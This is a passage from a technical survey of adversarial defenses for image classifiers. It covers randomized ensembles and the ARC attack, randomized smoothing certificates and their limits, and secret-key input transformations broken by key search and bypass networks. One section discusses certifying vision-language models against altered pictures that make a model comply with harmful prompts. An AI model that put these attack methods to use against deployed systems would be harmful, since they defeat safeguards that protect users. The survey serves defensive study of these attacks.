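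Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that for linear classifiers, each step of averaged PGD is equivalent to a step of PGD on a classifier the device never runs, whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. In their extreme case, two members have exactly opposite weights, so the gradients cancel and an attack that starts midway between them never moves, even though it could easily fool either one. Training methods that push gradients apart, such as GAL and TRS, can therefore make a randomized ensemble look more robust by weakening the attack.

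### Attacking one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which counts errors instead of relying on the average loss. Each iteration builds a step $s$ of length $\eta$, starting from zero:

1. ARC goes through the members in order, beginning with the one the device is most likely to run.
2. It approximates that member's scores by a linear function and finds the nearest boundary with another label. This gives a distance $\zeta$ and a direction $g$ of length one.
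3. It turns the step toward that boundary: $s' = \eta\,(s + \beta g)/\|s + \beta g\|$. If the boundary is within reach ($\zeta < \eta$), it makes $\beta$ large enough for the new step to cross it, whatever direction $s$ had before.
4. It applies $s'$, keeps the total perturbation within the budget, and runs every member to compute the expected accuracy. It replaces $s$ with $s'$ unless accuracy has gone up.
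5. After the last member, it adds $s$ to the perturbation, again unless this raises accuracy, and starts the next iteration from there.

In the example with two classifiers, a single iteration with $\eta = 1$ is enough. The first candidate is $(-1, 0)$, which lowers expected accuracy from 1 to 1/2. The attack then moves toward the second boundary and reaches about $(-0.11, -0.99)$, which fools the second classifier instead of the first, so expected accuracy is 1/2 at both points.

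For linear classifiers, if every member of the ensemble initially classifies the input correctly, ARC provably finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. It may not find the one that fools the most members. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because ARC relies on a linear approximation of them.

The main target was Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which pairs an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on adversarial examples made against the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new pairs on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

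| Dataset | Adversarially trained network, PGD | Same network, ARC | BAT pair, averaged PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The pair's apparent 15-point gain over the single network on CIFAR-10 disappears under the ARC attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pair is about 5 points worse, but they attack the pair with ARC and the single network with PGD. When both are attacked with ARC, the difference is under 2 points.

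The second network got 0% right on every dataset under an attack aimed at it, as expected without adversarial training. Even without ARC, an attacker did more damage by targeting the first network alone than by targeting the average when the device ran that network at least 80% of the time. Giving averaged PGD ten random restarts raised the pair's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 63.0%, which makes sense if the attack was maximizing the wrong quantity.

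ARC can also fall short, as in the SVHN row, where it left 52% accuracy. An attacker who fooled the first network on the 51% of pictures where that is possible, and the second on the rest, would leave at most 50%, as long as the device runs the first network at least half the time.

Diversity training without adversarial training fared much worse. An ensemble that chose among three DVERGE networks kept 43.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under averaged PGD but only 14.9% under ARC. Each network withstood about 87% of the perturbations aimed at the others but none of those aimed at itself.

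### When a random choice helps

For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing pays. Sort the test pictures by what the attacker can do within his budget. Let $D$ be the share on which he can fool either model but not both at once, $B$ the share on which one perturbation fools both, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ the shares on which he can fool only model 1 or only model 2. If the device runs model 1 with probability $q$, its error rate under the best attack is

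$$E(q) = D\max(q, 1-q) + B + q\,S_1 + (1-q)\,S_2.$$

This function is made of two straight lines that meet at $q = 1/2$, so its lowest point is there or at one of the ends. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' separate error rates under attack, an equal mixture has an error rate of $(e_1 + e_2 - D)/2$. It beats both models exactly when

$$D > |e_1 - e_2|.$$

Mixing therefore helps when the models are about equally robust and often no single perturbation fools both. In Meunier and colleagues' example with cats and dogs, both classifiers have an error rate of 1 under attack, and $D$ consists of the cats, which are half of the pictures. The formula gives 3/4, as before.

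BAT's second model always fails under attack, so $e_2 = 1$. Since $D$ can't exceed $e_1$, the equal mixture's error rate is at least 1/2. The CIFAR-10 pair's robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, so the measured 61.1% must be wrong. The uneven splits that looked best in testing, 80–20 and 90–10, were another sign of error, because an uneven split can never be the only best choice for two models.

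For $M$ models with error rates $e_1 \le \dots \le e_M$, the mixture's error rate lies between the smallest value of $e_k/k$ and $e_M$, so a mixture can never be worse than its worst member. An ensemble that averages its members' scores can be. If an attacker can fool one model on half of the pictures and a second model on the other half, and each model is extremely confident when it errs, the averaged ensemble is wrong every time, while a random choice between the two models is wrong half the time.

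The same work proposes BARRE, a training method for these mixtures. Each new member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself, so it doesn't end up as fragile as BAT's second model. The table compares BARRE with MRBoost, a method for training ensembles whose scores the device averages. All accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255.

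| Network | One model | Four models, averaged (MRBoost) | Four models, one drawn (BARRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 52.1% |

The randomized ensembles match the deterministic ones with a quarter of the computation per picture, which helps on a phone, though they need the same storage. The gain over one model is only 3 to 4 points, and most of it doesn't depend on BARRE. Five ResNet-20s that differed only in their random starting weights got 45.8% with ordinary adversarial training. The theoretical limit for four ResNet-18s is 87%, so perturbations evidently still transfer between members much of the time. The figures also assume that the attacker gets only one try per picture.

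### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

If there are only two labels, then for any mixture of classifiers, some deterministic classifier does at least as well against an attacker with a fixed budget. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers "dog", and let $h_u$ be the deterministic classifier that answers "dog" whenever $p(x) > u$. Suppose an attacker altering a picture of a dog can push $p$ no lower than 0.7. The mixture then errs 30% of the time, while $h_u$ errs when $u$ is 0.7 or more, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for cats, using the highest value of $p$ the attacker can reach. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same error rate as the mixture, so at least one of them does no worse.

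In the cat and dog example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that is always wrong under attack, and the rest give one that always answers "cat", with an error rate of 1/2. The average is 3/4, the mixture's own error rate. (With more than two labels, a single threshold no longer settles the answer, and the argument doesn't carry over directly.)

This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' proof that, for two labels, a mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier, because the proof assumes a different attacker. He incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each picture he alters, and the mixture runs its second classifier with a probability below $\lambda$. The penalty for altering a picture to fool only that classifier exceeds the expected gain, so he leaves such pictures alone. The guaranteed improvement is always smaller than $\lambda$, so it disappears as $\lambda$ approaches zero. An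 attacker who holds the weights and has a fixed budget incurs no penalty, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. Meunier and colleagues' theorem does cover a fixed budget, but it leaves open whether a deterministic classifier could do as well.

The deterministic replacement takes more computation because the device has to run every member to calculate $p(x)$. Random filters or noise have too many possible draws to run them all, so *Distributional Adversarial Loss* fixes a few random strings in advance and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. The paper tests this on Random Projection Filters, a network that draws some of its filters at random, and reports that the fixed version resisted several attacks better than the original. The vote may explain that gain, since it combines several draws. A vote wouldn't help in the example with two linear classifiers, because the attack leaves one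 vote for each label.

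## What do smoothing certificates guarantee?

A smoothing certificate rules out label changes within a stated $\ell_2$ radius of one picture. It is useful even if someone altered the picture before the device received it. If the device certifies a radius of 0.64 around the altered picture, and the attacker moved the original by less than that, then the attack did not change the label.

The certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a model that misclassifies a cat as a dog can certify "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly labeled pictures.

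### What a radius of 0.5 covers

A change of length 0.5 that is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by 0.009, or about 2.3 steps on the 256-step scale, which nobody would see. If the same change is concentrated on one pixel, it shifts each of the three colors by about 74 steps and leaves an off-color dot. Turning a single black pixel white takes a change of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

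The same radius allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly across them would shift each by a third of a step. Image files store values in whole steps, so the attacker could change about 11% of the values by one step each and would have to leave the rest unchanged. Brightening the whole photograph by 1% of the full range requires a change of length 3.9.

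The $\ell_\infty$ norm has the same problem. Changing each of $d$ values by $\epsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a certified radius $R$ covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, and covering 4/255 on ImageNet requires 6.1. With Gaussian noise, no method can improve this conversion using the votes alone, because Cohen and colleagues' formula is the best possible in every direction, including the one that changes all values equally.

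Defenders can choose noise that suits another kind of change. With uniform noise, Lin and colleagues report 80.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1.0 (the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), though their votes come from an approximation of the network. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to geometric changes (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*). Each certificate still covers only the kind of change it was designed for, and an attacker can use a different kind.

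### Certified accuracy since 2019

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* compares the main methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy at four $\ell_2$ radii.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier (2020) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
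| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged (2022) | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned (2022) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on its worst errors (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against the smoothed model, still leads at the two smaller radii. Its basic version certified 58% at a radius of 0.5, so the 63.4% probably comes from a version trained with extra data. The 2025 method leads by 2.7 and 3.8 points at the larger radii. It was tested on only 500 images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 2 points, so either lead could be due to chance.

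The 2025 method starts from a flaw in one-step denoising. If $u$ is the standard Gaussian noise that the device added, before scaling by $\sigma$, and $\hat u$ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier receives

$$x + \sigma(u - \hat u).$$

Errors in the estimate therefore matter more as the noise grows. During training, the method adjusts the noise with a PGD-like step until the denoised image misleads the classifier, then trains the classifier on that image. Certification stays the same.

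Certified accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the method. The table's diffusion rows use ResNet-110, a small network. Sun and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier with 87 million parameters and reached 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 45.2% in the table.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with noise of $\sigma = 1.0$ certified 37.8% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 19.4% at 2.0. The 2025 method certified 74% and 40% at those radii, and 29% at 3.0. But it was tested on only 100 photographs, so its 6-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning at a radius of 0.5 is a difference of six photographs.

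### How much noise to use

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The last two rows are for their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each picture.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
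| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 1.0$ | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen per picture, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Chosen per picture, classifier fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros come from sampling. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no picture can have a radius above

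$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, that limit is $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, all in agreement, so a defender who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise and accept lower accuracy.

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0% at radii of 0.5 and 0.75 over an earlier method that also varied the noise. The first gain is about 6 percentage points. A fixed noise level of 0.5 beats both of their versions at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though its classifier had no fine-tuning. On ImageNet, a fixed level of 0.5 also beats the fine-tuned version up to a radius of 1.5, and a fixed level of 1.0 beats it at 2.0. Choosing the noise per picture gives one system some protection at every radius, but fixed noise is the better choice for a designer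 who knows which radius he needs.

Varying the noise also makes certificates harder to prove, because an attacker who changes the picture might change the noise level too. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out how little the level can vary. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. Noise that is 5% weaker has a length of about 26.3, so a base classifier could tell the two levels apart from the length alone and answer differently for each.

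Súkeník and colleagues prove that, when a label wins 99.9% of the votes, a certificate for one CIFAR-10 picture cannot cover another if the noise level for one is less than 95.3% of the level for the other. The threshold for ImageNet is 99.4%. They conclude that earlier methods that varied the noise between inputs had no valid guarantee. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying that the noise level stays constant throughout the radius.

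### Classes and pictures that lose out

Noise doesn't affect all classes equally. Súkeník and colleagues explain that smoothing shrinks a class whose region is bounded or convex and expands the classes around it. Suppose each picture is a point on a line, and the base classifier labels points between $-1$ and 1 "cat" and all others "dog". With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed classifier labels only points between about $-0.93$ and 0.93 "cat". With $\sigma = 1.5$, it never outputs "cat", because even for a picture at 0, the base classifier labels only 49.5% of the noisy copies "cat". Average accuracy might barely change if cats are rare. Using less noise near the boundary would help, but the noise level can't vary freely from picture to picture.

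Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, object to averages more generally. An attacker may care about one picture, and the defender can't tell from a certified accuracy of 60% whether that picture is among the 60%. They recommend comparing certificates picture by picture and using whichever valid formula gives the largest radius.

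Most experiments calculate the certified radius as if all the votes the leading class didn't get went to a single rival. This can miss protection that Cohen and colleagues' full formula certifies. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%, the usual calculation certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of $0.58\sigma$.

### Ensembles of smoothed models

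The theorem applies to any base classifier, so a defender can average several networks and smooth the result. The certificate then holds against an attacker who has every network's weights.

Horváth and colleagues explain why averaging should help. Under noise, the correct label's lead over its closest rival varies from copy to copy. If the lead is roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the correct label wins with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, and the certified radius is $\sigma m/s$. Averaging $k$ networks leaves the mean about the same but reduces the variation. If the leads of any two networks have correlation $\zeta$, the radius grows by a factor of

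$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+\zeta(k-1)}},$$

which can never exceed $1/\sqrt{\zeta}$. With a correlation of 0.5, three networks increase the radius by 22%, ten by 35%, and no number by more than 41%. This fits their finding that three to five networks provide most of the benefit. Drawing more noisy copies from one network only measures its vote share more precisely, whereas averaging networks can raise the vote share itself.

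On 500 CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.5$, averaging ten networks trained only with added noise raised certified accuracy from 42.2% to 49.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at 1.0. For networks trained with SmoothAdv, accuracy at the same radii went from 46.0% to 45.8% and from 37.2% to 38.8%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Ensembles therefore add little once training has made the votes more consistent.

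Averaging also makes a network wrong more often on pictures it usually gets wrong. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a related effect on ImageNet from taking five votes instead of one for each draw of the certified noise. Certified accuracy rose because the correct class won by larger margins on easy pictures, but clean accuracy fell.

### Attacks and the gap between proof and measurement

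No attack can defeat a correctly computed certificate, except in the rare case of an unlucky sample, but attacks can expose one that researchers computed incorrectly. Khilji and colleagues measured the size of such an error in AuditVotes, whose filter discards noisy copies with less than 90% confidence. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the system's own calculation gives 60.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but a valid calculation for the same predictions gives 32.0%. Smoothing without the filter gives 39.2%, so the filter raised the reported accuracy while lowering the accuracy that can be proved.

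They then searched for label changes around 128 pictures and confirmed one inside the claimed radius for 12 of them, at 86% to 99% of the claimed distance. These results don't measure how often the claim fails across the dataset, and failing to find a label change for the other 116 pictures doesn't prove that the claimed radius is safe for them.

Attacks also test robustness beyond the certified radius. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks trained for smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A change within that budget can have an $\ell_2$ length of 12.2, more than six times the largest radius that 100,000 copies could certify. Their best attack produced the chosen wrong label only 40.3% of the time. An attacker who accepts any wrong label should do better, so the result doesn't show that the networks are robust at that distance.

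CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked kept 48.7% accuracy. A smoothed model needs a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 to prove robustness to the same changes. At a radius of 1.75, Horváth and colleagues' best ensemble had a certified accuracy of 25.0%. Part of the gap arises because the $\ell_2$ certificate must also cover many changes outside the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A stronger attack could still lower the 48.7%, but a defender who needs $\ell_\infty$ robustness gives up a lot of apparent accuracy to get a proof.

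### Confidence and computer arithmetic

Each certificate has a probability of up to $\alpha$ of being false. If a device certifies a million pictures with $\alpha = 0.001$, it may issue up to about 1,000 false certificates on average. This number is easy to reduce by lowering $\alpha$. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$.

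Methods that avoid most of the sampling may need a stronger assumption. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the prediction errors on held-out pictures. Standard conformal guarantees hold on average over new pictures that resemble the held-out ones. An attacker can choose pictures that don't, so such a guarantee is weaker than one based on sampling votes for the specific picture.

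The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. Suppose a computer could draw noise only in multiples of 0.01. A color value of 0.500 plus noise would always end in 0, and a value of 0.503 would always end in 3. A base classifier could then recover part of the original value from the last digit, however large the noise was. Floating-point numbers have many more digits, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) uses their rounding to construct a simple classifier that gets false certificates.

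An ordinarily trained network is unlikely to rely on such digits, but a theorem about every base classifier must also hold for one that does. The same work proposes a sampling procedure that restores the guarantee. Careful rounding in the final formula isn't enough, because it doesn't cover errors in generating the noise or running the network, as Khilji and colleagues acknowledge after using it in one experiment. The device also needs random numbers that nobody has tampered with.

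### Language and vision-language models

A vision-language model returns text, so there are no fixed labels to count. Seferis and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the picture, keep the written prompt the same, and have a second model judge each answer. For content moderation, the judge labels answers harmful or harmless. For a robot, the labels are its possible commands, such as opening the gripper. For open-ended questions, the judge groups answers that mean the same thing, and the method picks the largest group.

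In the moderation case, the model and the judge together form an ordinary base classifier, so the theorem applies to the judge's verdict without further assumptions. A claim about the answers themselves requires an assumption about the judge. Let $p$ be the true share of harmless answers and $q$ the share that the judge calls harmless. If the judge errs with probability $\epsilon$ on both kinds of answer, then

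$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

When $q$ is above 1/2 and $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, $p$ is at least $q$. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the certificate remains valid for any judge with an error rate below 1/2.

But their proof only works if both kinds of error are equally common. Suppose the judge never rejects a harmless answer but accepts 40% of harmful ones. If only a third of the answers are harmless, the judge still accepts $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.4 = 60\%$ of them. Enough votes would then certify "harmless", even though most of the answers are harmful and both error rates are below 0.5.

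The smoothing theorem requires a classifier that labels each noisy copy independently, but in the open-ended case an answer's group can depend on which answers came before it. The proof also covers only two kinds of answer.

One study tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on harmful prompts from earlier work in which altered pictures made a model comply. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radius from 100 noisy copies was about half that from 10,000. Of the four prompts plotted, one could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful answers under noise. Smoothing can stabilize a refusal only if the model usually refuses under noise. Even with 10,000 copies, no certified radius could exceed 1.6, far below the $\ell_2$ distance of 12.2 that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows on a 224-by-224 picture.

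These certificates don't cover changes to the prompt. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model, but they know of no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise for letters and words. They describe existing certificates for text as early work that covers a few simple cases, such as replaced characters.

Guarantees against replaced characters are hard to get, as a simple scheme shows. Suppose the device makes many copies of a prompt, blanks out each character with probability 0.9, and takes a vote on whether the request is harmful. If an attacker replaces $k$ characters, each copy has probability $0.9^k$ of hiding them all, in which case the attack can't change the model's answer on that copy. Even a unanimous vote is safe only while $0.9^k$ is above 1/2, which allows six replacements. Blanking out 99% of the characters would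 allow 68, but the model would have to judge a 1,000-character prompt from about ten characters. The guarantee also assumes that every other character keeps its place, so it doesn't cover an attacker who inserts text.

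## Secret keys in front of the model, and whether they can be recovered

An attacker can average over fresh randomness because the device keeps drawing from a distribution he knows. Supporters of secret keys want the defender to draw only once, before training, and keep the result secret as the key. The device then uses the key to transform every input in the same way before classifying it. An attacker who has the weights but not the key can't compute the classifier's outputs or the correct gradient.

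Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, based the use of a secret key on Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. They argue that earlier defenses failed because the attacker knew, or could easily learn, everything the defender knew. They also doubt that any defense without a secret will find much practical use.

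### Shuffling pixels with a key

Taran and colleagues chose the simplest transformation they could, a secret reordering of all the pixels. They trained and tested a network on reordered MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels and so about $10^{1930}$ possible orders. The C&W attack raised an ordinary network's error rate from 1% to 100%, but the keyed network's only from 3% to between 9% and 15%, depending on the norm. FGSM raised the keyed network's error rate to 18%. However, the researchers apparently computed these perturbations on ordinary networks, so the test measured only whether such perturbations still work after the shuffle. Taran and colleagues later proposed key-based diversified aggregation, which combines several classifiers that each have their own key.

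Shuffling the whole picture destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) instead divide each CIFAR-10 picture into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and use one secret key to reorder the 48 color values within every block. There are $48!$ possible keys, or about $10^{61}$. Their network classified 91.6% of clean pictures correctly. They attacked it with a guessed key by shuffling each picture with the guess, running PGD, and undoing the shuffle. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the network kept 89.7% accuracy, nearly twice the 46% they cite for adversarial training.

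Larger blocks allow more keys but reduce accuracy. Clean accuracy was 94.1% with 2-by-2 blocks, which allow only 479 million orderings, and 73.5% with 16-by-16 blocks. *Beyond Classification* (2026) also found that shuffling pixels in larger blocks makes images harder to classify.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, added two transformations that leave the values in place. Bit flipping uses the key to select half the values in each block and replaces each selected value $v$ with $255 - v$. FFX encryption selects half the values in the same way but replaces them using a table generated from a password. For a block of $n$ values, the number of possible selections is

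$$\binom{n}{n/2} = \frac{n!}{\big((n/2)!\big)^2},$$

which is about 32 trillion for a 4-by-4 block but only 924 for a 2-by-2 block. An attacker with the weights could try all 924 in minutes.

### Guessed keys, averaged keys and substitute models

The table shows how often four attacks fooled each 4-by-4 version on CIFAR-10 pictures that it had classified correctly. In the first, the attacker tries random keys and uses one that gives good accuracy on a batch of pictures. In the second, he sums gradients over 30 random keys (EOT). In the third, he trains a substitute network with his own key and attacks that. In the fourth, he searches for the real key step by step.

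| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Random keys | 30 keys averaged | Substitute network | Key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 91.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Bit flipping | 93.4% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 77.8% |
| FFX encryption | 92.3% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 3.3% |

The failure of averaging gradients over keys is weak evidence of security. A keyed device uses one fixed key, and its network was trained only on pictures transformed with that key. The other 30 keys give the network scrambled input, so the average of their gradients reflects its behavior on pictures it will never receive.

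The search starts with a random selection of values, swaps two entries at a time, and keeps each swap that improves the network's accuracy on 128 pictures. A block of 48 values has 1,128 pairs, so ten passes took about 11,000 accuracy checks. That was enough to break a defense with 32 trillion keys, because a partly correct key partly restores the network's accuracy. In a well-designed cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, so the attacker can't tell that he is close.

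AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the search requires the model's weights, which the attackers considered here have. Bit flipping and FFX encryption have the same number of selections, so the number of keys can't explain why the search broke only one of them. The difference is probably due to the password. The researchers let the attacker assume any password, but a wrong one gives a wrong replacement table, which swapping would not correct. An attacker could also try to learn the table.

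Keyed networks also make it easy to test a guessed key. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, report accuracy of 92–93% with the right key and 12–20% with wrong ones. They present this gap as a way to make stolen models useless, but a thief can also use it to check whether a key is right.

### A secret starting point for each picture's code

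*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) introduces LINAC, a defense whose transformation is meant to be harder for attackers to imitate than a shuffle. LINAC trains a tiny network on each picture to output a pixel's color from its coordinates, so the network's weights become a compressed description of the picture, called an implicit neural representation. LINAC stops the training early, which loses some detail, then records the activations of one of the tiny network's hidden layers at every pixel and passes those to the classifier instead of the colors.

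The key is one of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible 64-bit seeds. It determines the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which the network receives the pixels, so a picture always gets the same code from the same seed but a different code from another. With the right seed, the classifier labeled 93.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random seeds, testing each on 100 pictures. The average accuracy was about 30%, compared with 10% by chance, so codes made with different seeds have something in common. The best seed reached 57%, and none came close to the real key. The researchers then trained a full substitute model with each of the ten best seeds and attacked those models. They also attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks, along with ten modified versions of LINAC that reconstruct the picture's colors and are easier to differentiate.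 The table shows the defended classifier's accuracy on the resulting pictures for each kind of attack. A picture counts as correct only if it survived every attack of that kind.

| Source of the perturbations | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| Ten LINAC models with guessed keys | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Network adversarially trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 55.0% | 79.4% |
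| Ten color-reconstructing models | 51.2% | 71.9% |
| Network adversarially trained for $\ell_2$ | 39.2% | 71.9% |
| All 23 models together | 37.0% | 68.4% |
| Bypass attack | 35.3% | 61.2% |

Perturbations from a single adversarially trained network that used no key did much more damage here than attacks that copied the defense with a guessed key. Copying the defense this way seems like the natural attack, and AprilPyone and Kiya relied on it heavily. Testing only guessed keys would have given about twice the robustness that remained under the full set of attacks.

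### Bypassing the key

The last row of the table comes from an attack that never looks for the key. Rusu and colleagues call it parametric bypass approximation. The attacker has the classifier's weights $\theta$ and the training pictures. He freezes the classifier and trains a new network $h_\psi$ to sit in front of it, in place of the secret transformation:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\, y)\big].$$

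The new network $h_\psi$ only has to turn an ordinary picture into an input that the frozen classifier $f_\theta$ labels correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the secret transformation. The combination $f_\theta(h_\psi(x))$ is differentiable, so the attacker runs PGD on it and sends the results to the real device. He doesn't need to query the device beforehand or guess the key.

In the attack on LINAC, the combined model classified 95.4% of clean pictures correctly, more than the defended classifier itself, and PGD reduced the combined model's accuracy to zero. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the classifier itself is not robust and that the secret step provides all the protection. On the real classifier, the same perturbations left 35.3% accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ test, less than the 47% that adversarial training alone kept in 2018 at nearly the same budget. Combining the bypass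 with the 23 other models picture by picture would probably lower LINAC's accuracy further. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that it is robust.

The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network defended by block-wise pixel shuffling from 97.0% on clean images to 0% under either budget. The network had looked fairly robust to earlier attacks from adversarially trained networks, which left it with 69% accuracy in the $\ell_2$ test.

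A shuffle is probably easy to bypass because it is linear. It multiplies the vector of a block's 48 values by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The same matrix applies to every block, so a learned matrix with 2,304 entries could replace it exactly. Trying all $48!$ orders would be impossible, but the attacker can find a good matrix by gradient descent. LINAC's code is much harder to imitate because it comes from a separate training run for each picture.

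### Why counting keys proves little

The number of keys limits only an attacker who tries them one by one until he finds the right one. An attacker who wants a wrong label doesn't need the right key, since he succeeds whenever

$$f_\theta\big(t_K(x+\delta)\big) \neq y$$

for the device's key $K$, however he found $\delta$. If a perturbation computed with a random wrong key fools the device with probability $q$, he needs $1/q$ guesses on average. That number doesn't depend on how many keys exist.

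The clearest example is *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), which adapts a public vision transformer to shuffled pictures in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all 87 million parameters, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains 1.4 million new ones and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker adapts the same public model with a guessed key and attacks the result under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

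| Block | Possible keys | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | about $10^{61}$ | 81.5% | 51.6% |
| 8 by 8 | about $10^{356}$ | 80.7% | 7.6% |
| 16 by 16 | about $10^{1884}$ | 79.6% | 0.7% |

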